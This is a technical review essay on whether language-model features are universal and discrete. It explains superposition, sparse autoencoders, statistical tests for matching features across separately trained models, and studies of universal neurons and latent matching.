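# Testing whether language model features are universal and discrete

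## Features, sparse autoencoders and the claim of universality

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, these include billions of learned weights and, for every piece of text the model processes, long lists of intermediate results. Nobody designs these intermediate results or can read them directly, so much of the field assumes that they consist of separate meaningful parts, called features ("this is French", "this is a legal document"), and that models trained separately learn much the same features.

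That assumption combines two claims, that features are universal and that they are discrete, and either could be wrong while the other is right. Each model might have its own features. Or the supposed features might be arbitrary divisions of something continuous, the way colour names divide the spectrum.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called an activation, and later layers build on it. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small model that researchers often study, each activation has 2,304 entries. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with 2,304 axes, and a direction as an arrow from the origin.

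In language models, a single axis, or neuron, usually doesn't stand for one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Concepts line up better with directions that run across many axes. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors for single words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies near "queen". But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, solved 75% of such analogies in one set of tests and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

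Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the observation into a general claim, the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose feature $i$ is present in the input with strength $s_i$, and the model gives it the direction $w_i$. Then the activation $x$ is a weighted sum:

$$x = s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + s_3 w_3 + \dots$$

The strengths may depend on the text in any complicated way. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear.

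Researchers define features differently. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The word "reliably" builds some universality into this definition, which makes it awkward to use when testing universality. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature more broadly, as any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not a model computes it. For comparing models, a feature is best defined as a property of the input that a given model represents, whatever tool a researcher uses to find it. This definition leaves open whether another model represents the same property.

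The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about all features. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric shells and language models that place numbers on a spiral. If the hypothesis covers only some features, it is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose stating it for one model, one location in the model, one feature and one dataset at a time. The choice of feature matters because a feature can seem to be missing from a model when the researcher looks for it under the wrong description. In one example from their survey, linear classifiers trained on the activations of a model that plays the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with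 99%.

### Superposition

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, Gemma-2-2B could hold at most 2,304 features in an activation. The superposition hypothesis is that models hold more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to draw. They generated artificial features, squeezed them into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$, and trained the network to recover them:

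$$x = Ws, \qquad s' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often each was absent. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

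Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's arrow gives 0.31, although the neighbour is absent. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes this false reading. But if the features on both sides of the absent one are active together, the false reading is 0.62 and the bias removes only half of it. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, because then two features are rarely active together.

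Garg and colleagues calculated how many features can be stored in a given number of dimensions and still be read linearly. Suppose at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1. If the overlap between any two directions stays below $\epsilon/k$, the false readings add up to less than $\epsilon$. Random directions in a high-dimensional space overlap so little that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough. For fixed $k$ and $\epsilon$, the number of storable features therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Non-linear decoding needs fewer dimensions, because the number required grows roughly with $k$ instead of $k^2$. Whether trained models use this capacity is an empirical question.

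### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition leaves the researcher with a recovery problem: the sum $x$ is visible, and the strengths and directions behind it are not. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

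$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each entry $z_i$ is the value of one latent, a learned unit of the SAE. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it is active. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons. Training minimises

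$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The sum, known as an L1 penalty, penalises activity, and the researcher sets its weight $\lambda$.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $K$ largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. The loss then contains only the reconstruction error. In the notation of *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), the encoder is $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed the rule so that $K$ is an average over a batch of activations, which lets a complicated token have more active latents than a simple one. SAE builders also tend to fix the length of the decoder directions at 1, as in *Llama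 Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Otherwise, training could shrink the latent values and lengthen the directions to compensate.

Suppose an SAE for two-dimensional activations has no biases and three latents. The decoder directions are (1, 0) for a latent active mainly on French text, (0, 1) for one active mainly on legal text, and (0.6, 0.8) for one active mainly on French legal text. The encoder uses the same three vectors. For the activation $x$ = (1.3, 1.5), it computes 1.3, 1.5 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98. A TopK rule with $K$ = 1 keeps only the largest value, which belongs to the French legal latent. The reconstruction is 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58), and the squared error is 0.0196.

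A second description of the same activation uses the "French" latent at 1.3 and the "legal" latent at 1.5, which together rebuild it exactly. The L1 loss is $2.8\lambda$ for this pair and $0.0196 + 1.98\lambda$ for the single "French legal" latent. At $\lambda$ = 0.1, the single latent has the lower loss, 0.22 against 0.28. At $\lambda$ = 0.01, the pair does, 0.028 against 0.039. Real training averages over many activations, but the problem remains that the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ determines which latents describe the same model activation.

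### Latents are not features

A feature belongs to the model, while a latent is part of the SAE. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers adopted "latent" because "feature" had come to cover several ideas. Older papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both.

Some latents do seem to capture something that the model uses. The best-known one, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers artificially raised its value, the model began to write about the bridge. But latents can fail to match the model's features in several ways. An SAE can miss a lot. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth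 of the computing power. The latents also depend on the SAE's training data. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. And a latent that seems to represent "begins with e" may be inactive on "elephant" because another latent already covers that word.

Dictionary size also affects which latents an SAE learns. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one that was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 latents they found three: one was more active on letters, another on digits, and the third was active on base64 strings that encode readable text. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the SAEs. Two models may likewise share a feature while their SAEs have different latents, so an unmatched latent is weak evidence of a feature specific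 to one model.

### Where the claim of universality comes from

The claim is older than today's language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks of identical design from different seeds, the random numbers that fix a network's starting weights. All four were about equally accurate. The researchers matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly over the same images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared a core of features, but that some rarer features appeared in only some networks. They also found that groups of neurons in different networks spanned the same small subspaces, even though the individual neurons' vectors differed.

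The claim of universality and its name come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image models. The last of its three speculative claims was that analogous features, connected by analogous circuits, form across models and tasks. *Zoom In* reported neurons that detect curves in four different architectures, but called its evidence anecdotal. It also noted that correlation is weak evidence that two features are the same, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate strongly. It suggested that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if universality held in its strongest form, but would have to concentrate on a handful of important models if it mostly failed.

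Bricken and colleagues extended the claim to language models and SAEs. They found many similar latents in two small models trained from different seeds, and remarked that one would expect this if models were "literally representing some finite, discrete set of features in superposition". That expectation is reasonable, but finding similar latents does not establish that the features are discrete, because two models could share a smooth structure that the same kind of SAE cuts up in similar ways. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the agreement might come from the method, provided the method behaves consistently. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a weaker form of universality, in which the latents of two models may differ while the spaces they span have a similar shape.

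Two models do not share axes, and any comparison of their features has to account for this. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a model's word embeddings by an invertible matrix, and applying the inverse to the weights that follow, gives a model with identical behaviour but entirely different directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that such a change preserves the strengths of the features but not their directions. This is a good reason to compare when latents are active on the same text before comparing their directions.

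### Three meanings of "discrete"

Researchers who call features discrete may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

They may mean that features have discrete values, so that a feature is either on or off. The linear representation hypothesis does not require this. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it is both sparse and graded. SAE latents work the same way. We cannot tell whether a latent's non-zero values cluster from the fact that it is zero on nearly all tokens. Bricken and colleagues did find some nearly binary latents, associated with memorised phrases such as standard licence text.

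"Discrete" can also mean that features have separate directions, with nothing meaningful between them. The alternative is a manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space along which the values of a concept lie. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes a manifold as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. He suggests that if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuum. The curve detectors in *Zoom In* are a clear example from vision. As an image of a curve rotates, one detector's activation gradually falls while the activation of the detector for the next orientation rises, and together the detectors cover all 360 degrees. These neurons are also the essay's main example of universality, so features can evidently be both continuous and shared between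 models.

The third possible meaning is that there is a single correct list of features. Elhage and colleagues have the intuition that "cat" and "car" are features while "cat + car" is a mixture, but the "French legal" example shows how hard it can be to tell a feature from a mixture. Yao and colleagues describe a general form of this ambiguity, in which multiplying the dictionary by an invertible matrix and the latent values by its inverse leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A sparsity penalty rules out most of this remixing but generally not all of it, and SAEs that differ only in their seed do return partly different lists. A manifold could explain this, because many evenly spaced sets of latents cover a circle equally well. Overlapping concepts with perfectly separate directions could also explain it, so the lack of a single correct list does not by itself show that the underlying structure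 is continuous.

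## Stating the null hypothesis and what would count against it

A null hypothesis is a statement that researchers try to reject with a statistical test, usually that there is no effect or pattern. "Language models have no universal, discrete features" is a poor null hypothesis because an experiment could refute the part about universality without refuting the part about discreteness, or the reverse. It is better to split it into two null hypotheses, one for each property.

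The correspondence null is that a feature of one model has a counterpart in a separately trained model no more often than a stated baseline predicts. The continuity null is that, within a single model, activations between two supposed features occur about as often as a smooth distribution would produce them and carry intermediate meanings. A gap between the features would count against continuity. If there were one, ordinary text would rarely produce the intermediate activations, and if a researcher created them artificially, the model's output would jump from one meaning to the other instead of changing gradually.

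The two nulls give four combinations:

| Features are | Matching latents between models | Retraining an SAE on one model | Points between supposed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and discrete | Nearly as many matches as between two SAEs trained on one model | Mostly the same latents return | Rare, and the output jumps |
| Universal and continuous | Latents may match poorly, but the manifolds they cover correspond | Latents can shift along the same manifold | Common, with the same intermediate meanings in both models |
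| Model-specific and discrete | No more matches than the baseline | Mostly the same latents return | Rare, and the output jumps |
| Model-specific and continuous | No more matches than the baseline, and the manifolds differ too | Latents can shift along the same manifold | Common, with intermediate meanings that the other model lacks |

Matching scores are easy to misread when features are continuous. Suppose two models both arrange the hours of the day around a circle. An SAE on model A has latents for 0 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 24 o'clock, while an SAE on model B has latents for 4 to 12, 12 to 20 and 20 to 4. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure the co-activation of latents $j$ and $k$, with activities $h_j$ and $h_k$, as

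$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs. If the latents are simply on or off and all hours are equally common, the best pairs overlap for 4 hours in 24 and each latent is on for 8, so $\rho$ = 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7 nothing matches, although the two models have the same structure.

Retraining SAEs can also give ambiguous evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that single latents can be unstable across SAEs while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. It recommends treating the choice of object (neuron, feature, subspace) as a hypothesis and checking the neighbouring levels. A continuum would produce stable subspaces with unstable latents, but strongly correlated discrete features could too.

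Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most developed case for discreteness in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ "atoms" from a fixed dictionary, and that the atoms occur in all combinations with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active entries per text, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ active entries for some texts. An SAE too small to hold the whole dictionary should recover the most common atoms first, so its latents should reappear in larger SAEs.

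Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the shared percentage was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

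These comparisons all stay within one model, so they don't test the correspondence null. They are also weaker evidence against continuity than they look. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Suppose a larger SAE has eight latents evenly spaced on a circle. Any direction on that circle is within 22.5 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.92, so a latent that a smaller SAE placed anywhere on the circle would have a match. However, the larger SAEs also kept about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, whereas ordinary clusters only became finer as their number grew. This result is harder to explain by subdivision alone.

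### Null distributions and p-values

To test the correspondence null, a researcher has to know what matching scores would look like if it were true. Those scores form the null distribution, and a permutation test builds one by shuffling. Run the same documents through two models, record when each latent is active, and compute the matching score. Then shuffle the documents for one model only, so that its activity on a recipe lines up with the other model's activity on a court ruling, and compute the score again. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

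$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) recommends this formula for interpretability in general. The p-value estimates how often a score at least this high would occur if the null were true, which is different from the probability that the null is true. With 20 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

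The title recalls a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. It is easy to make the same mistake when matching features, because each latent is usually scored by its best match. Suppose the correlations between unrelated latents are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pair has about a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding 0.3. But a latent with 10,000 candidate partners will have, on average, 13 or 14 that exceed 0.3 by chance, and the best of them will typically reach about 0.38.

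When a result is the largest found in a search, the test should repeat the entire search after every shuffle and keep the maximum each time. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this for the difference in a latent's mean activity between two groups of prompts. The largest difference was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles of the group labels, the largest differences averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, so p was below 0.005. It would have been wrong to compare 31.55 with the differences for one randomly chosen latent, because 31.55 was selected as the largest.

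Even a correct permutation test rejects only the claim that the models are unrelated, which hardly anyone believes. Both models read the same text, so two latents may match just because both respond to the word "Paris". A more useful baseline accounts for the similarity any two networks would show from reading the same tokens. Méloux and colleagues show that this matters for probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another model, Pythia-160M, the initial token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of named places. Untrained networks can serve as a baseline for SAEs in the same way.

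To test the continuity null, we can draw artificial activations from a smooth distribution with a similar spread and count how often they show a gap as deep as the one in the real activations. Shuffling documents between models can't test this null because it leaves each model's activations, including any gaps, unchanged.

### Supporting a null hypothesis

A high p-value doesn't show that features are model-specific, because the test may lack power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose 5% of features would match by chance, and a researcher checks 100 features and rejects the null if at least 10 match. Chance alone would produce that many matches less than 3% of the time. But if the true rate is 8%, the test detects the excess only about 28% of the time.

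An equivalence test can support the null. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest excess over chance that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Suppose 52 of 1,000 features match and chance predicts 50. The excess is 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.052 \times 0.948 / 1000} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

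and a 95% interval of about −1.2 to 1.6. With a margin of 2 points, this supports the claim that any excess is negligible. If 5 of 100 features had matched, the excess would have been exactly zero, but the interval would have run from about −4.3 to 4.3 and supported nothing. Very large samples have the opposite problem. With 5,300 matches among 100,000 features, the interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.44 points, so the excess is statistically significant and still negligible by the same margin.

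These intervals wrongly assume that each feature is an independent sample. All the latents come from the same two models and SAEs. Related latents tend to match or fail together, and in one-to-one matching, each match removes a candidate for the others. Suppose the 1,000 features form groups of 20, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the interval widens to roughly −2.8 to 3.2, so the result no longer supports the null.

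The choice of unit can affect the result substantially in real data. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on one small model and tested whether the SAEs disagreed more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was 0.026 on their scale. The 95% interval was 0.023 to 0.030 when they counted only the uncertainty from sampling documents, and 0.016 to 0.037 when they counted the variation between seeds instead. In three larger models, with ten seeds each, the intervals included zero.

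A test of universality should count each separately trained language model as one observation. Comparing more features within one pair of models cannot show how much the results would differ for another pair. The pairs aren't independent either, since five models give ten pairs but each model belongs to four of them. A valid confidence interval therefore has to come from leaving out or resampling whole models.

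### A floor and a ceiling

The number of matches also needs an upper reference point. Suppose 300 of 1,000 latents in model A match a latent in model B. That looks like evidence that most features are model-specific. But suppose two SAEs trained on model A with different seeds share only 350 latents. Most of the mismatch between the models could then come from the SAEs. If chance predicts 50 matches, the score's position between the floor and the ceiling is

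$$\frac{300 - 50}{350 - 50} \approx 0.83$$

The two models therefore show 83% of the above-chance agreement that the method finds within a single model. Calibrated similarity scores for whole representations correct for chance in a similar way.

The ceiling varies widely between setups. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents matched between retrained SAEs with only 15 latents each, against about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. A match rate of 30% between two models would therefore be poor for the small SAEs but close to the ceiling for the large ones, so the floor, ceiling and observed score must all use the same dictionary size, text and threshold. When the floor and ceiling are close, the ratio is nearly useless because a few matches can change it a lot. With a floor of 50 matches and a ceiling of 60, five extra matches move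 it by 0.5. Equivalence margins are also uninformative when the floor and ceiling are close, since a 2-point margin could cover the whole range between them.

A ratio near 1 is evidence that features are universal, but it doesn't rule out that they are continuous, because two SAEs might divide a shared circle at much the same places.

### Is there one complete list of features?

Lewis Smith's essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) questions whether there is a complete list of features to compare. Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way or that each direction has a single, human-readable meaning. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

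One of his arguments concerns what belongs in the catalogue. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with enough latents may learn nine compounds, such as "red circle", instead of the six components. An even larger SAE could have one latent for every text in its training data. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues answers part of this argument. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, the activations for red circles fill part of a plane, and a single compound direction can't reproduce them. But if both are either on or off, every red circle has the same activation, and one compound latent describes it perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the strengths to vary. Whether it applies to real models therefore depends on how much their features vary in strength.

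Smith's other main argument is that a system can act on something it doesn't explicitly represent. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, even if no internal variable represents the reason. A list of features would miss such knowledge. A commenter asked how to tell whether the hypothesis is false or is true but involves features humans can't read. Smith proposed looking for a structure that clearly serves an algorithm but can't be described in terms of one-dimensional directions. Another commenter suggested that a transformer's ordinary non-linear layers already qualify. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident, and that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong".

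The essay makes a strong case against assuming a complete catalogue but offers much less support for either null hypothesis. Two models could still have the same six components, or the same unlisted knowledge, and there could still be clear gaps between the components.

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, constructed an example in which there are two correct lists. A model has directions for a thousand animals, all inside a subspace of only fifty dimensions. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same subspace. The animal part of an activation $a$ therefore has two exact descriptions:

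$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction for animal $i$ and $c_i$ is its strength, and the primed symbols are the corresponding directions and strengths for attributes. Some of the model's circuits look up facts about elephants using the animal strengths. Others use the attribute strengths to process size for animals, houses and economies alike. If a dictionary includes both lists at full strength, its output is $2a$. Halving every strength brings the sum back to $a$, but then no latent has the value that the circuits use.

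Commenters objected that "elephant" in this model is only a name for a bundle of attributes, and that the attributes are the real units because an elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes would be indistinguishable. Bushnaq replied that the elephant direction is special because particular circuits read it. The model could also represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the "elephant" direction, with interference of about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. Which side is right in a given model depends on what its later layers read, which can't be determined from an SAE trained on activations alone.

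The example is hypothetical, although Bushnaq expects such cases to be common because there is little reason for separate circuits to share one list. It exposes a weakness in matching tests, since few latents would match if an SAE on one such model returned animals and an SAE on an identical model returned attributes. It also shows that one part of the continuity null can hold when the other fails. Text about animals may leave gaps between "elephant" and "parrot", while a circuit that reads size responds smoothly to every point between them.

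### Do scaling laws conflict with universality?

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that two claims cannot both be true: that superposition is a complete theory of how models represent features, and that models with the same training data and equal performance learn identical features. The argument starts from scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. If the number of parameters is fixed, the model's shape hardly affects the error.

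Take model A with 40 layers of 1,000 neurons and model B with 10 layers of 2,000. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the width squared, so both have about 40 million. Suppose both learn the same 4 million features and spread them evenly over their layers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total neurons | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Features per layer | 100,000 | 400,000 |
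| Features per neuron | 100 | 200 |

Model B packs its features twice as densely. Katta then uses a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each of $n$ features is active a fraction $q$ of the time, the number of neurons $m$ needed to recover them is at least proportional to $n\,q\log(1/q)$. Denser packing therefore requires features to be active less often. But how often a feature occurs depends on the text, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either superposition or universality needs revision.

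The weak step is treating the minimum number of neurons that could suffice as the actual number. If model A has neurons to spare, model B can pack the same features more densely without making them rarer. A commenter raised this possibility on *Scaling Laws and Superposition*, the forum post in which Katta first made the argument. Katta replied that he had assumed models operate near capacity and would like to know if they don't. Dividing features evenly among layers is also doubtful, since later layers build on earlier activations and can keep the same features.

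The number of parameters may be a tighter limit than the number of neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit) proves that for a broad class of problems, computing $m'$ features requires a number of parameters at least proportional to $m' \log m'$, but a number of neurons proportional only to $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. In the example, a layer of model B has four times as many features and four times as many parameters as a layer of model A, so the two layers are equally full by this measure.

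The premise that shape hardly matters has some support. Another commenter on the post quoted a result from the original scaling-law paper, in which a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the error of one with 48 narrower layers. But *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports that open language models are in strong superposition and that their error falls in inverse proportion to width. If width itself causes the improvement, models A and B wouldn't perform equally. Wider models, however, usually have more parameters too, so the trend alone doesn't show that width is the cause.

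Katta's argument also counts only against the strictest kind of universality, not against the weaker claim that features match more often than a baseline predicts. The commenter who suggested that models might have spare neurons also noted that small networks trained on modular addition reach minimal error with more than one algorithm, which already makes identical features unlikely.

### Interpretability as statistical inference

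Méloux and colleagues call for much more than p-values. They treat an explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data, and say researchers should report its uncertainty, test it against alternatives and check that no other explanation fits the data equally well. They consider failures of this last requirement, called identifiability, the field's most fundamental problem.

They illustrate it with a network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off A leaves the behaviour unchanged, and so does switching off B. The explanations "the output depends only on A" and "the output depends only on B" therefore fit equally well, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. Neither will a preference for simplicity, because the explanations differ only in which unit they name. Forcing A to 1 while $X$ is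 0 makes the output 1, which refutes the explanation that names only B. Forcing B to 1 while $X$ is 0 refutes the other, leaving only the explanation that includes both units.

Some researchers would object that a network has one real mechanism, whatever the statistics show. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Méloux and colleagues reply that their own argument is compatible with this view, since someone who seeks the true mechanism still needs evidence that distinguishes it from its rivals. Another objection is that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. They answer that many of the better methods, such as random baselines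 and cross-validation, are statistical. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

Their reply to realism seems right, and it also applies to the correspondence null. If several dictionaries reconstruct a model's activations equally well, two models may have the same set of acceptable dictionaries even though their SAEs learn different ones.

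## Neurons and features matched between separately trained models

The simplest test of the correspondence null is to run the same text through two models and look for units that are active on the same tokens. Researchers first found few matches between neurons, then found many between SAE latents. The strength of this evidence depends on the baseline used for comparison, and each study used a different one.

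### Universal neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each trained from a different random seed. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in the first model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron $j$ with the highest Pearson correlation, $\rho_{ij}$. The correlation is 1 when two neurons' activities rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

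To allow for a search over so many candidates (98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2), Gurnee and colleagues used a rotated-basis baseline. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the second model with random weighted mixtures of those neurons, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer's axes, and repeated the search. If $\bar\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$, the excess correlation of neuron $i$ over the four models $m$ is

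$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, although they acknowledged that any threshold is arbitrary. In the medium model, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. The results depended little on which of the four models they searched, since a neuron's best correlation was on average only 0.049 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one.

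The rotated baseline corrects for the size of the search and rules out that neurons are no more alike than arbitrary directions in the same layers. But two neurons that merely detect the same token, such as "on", can easily beat it. If the second model has a perfect copy of such a neuron, in a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, a random mixture of the whole layer will typically correlate with the copy at only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

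The most common family of universal neurons was active on one particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet each had a universal neuron that detected it. Other universal neurons depended on context, such as one that was active when the previous token contained a comma and another that was active throughout medical texts. The current token can't explain those, so at least some matches reflect more than a shared vocabulary. Many universal neurons were near-duplicates, including 105 for the start of a text, so the number of distinct features the models share is smaller than the number of universal neurons.

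The low share of universal neurons is weak evidence that features are model-specific, because two models could share a feature in superposition without having any neurons in common. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that disabling the few universal neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse, and that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints.

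### Comparing the arrangement of paired latents

Lan and colleagues paired SAE latents instead of neurons, then tested whether the paired latents' decoder directions are arranged similarly in both models.

Researchers ran 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of web text through two models with the same tokenizer. They paired each latent in one model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the latent in the other model's SAE whose activity correlated with it most. They then removed latents whose most activating tokens included punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding. They also removed pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

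For each surviving pair, the decoder direction of the latent in model A is a row of the matrix $X$, and the decoder direction of its partner in model B is the corresponding row of $Y$. Lan and colleagues compared the matrices with two measures that don't require the models to share axes or have the same number of dimensions.

Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to the directions along which its rows vary most, giving $U_X$ and $U_Y$. It then finds the weights $a$ and $b$ that make two weighted sums of columns correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs:

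$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(U_X a,\ U_Y b)$$

It repeats this for further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, then averages the correlations to get the score. A score of 1 means that a linear map can turn one reduced arrangement into the other.

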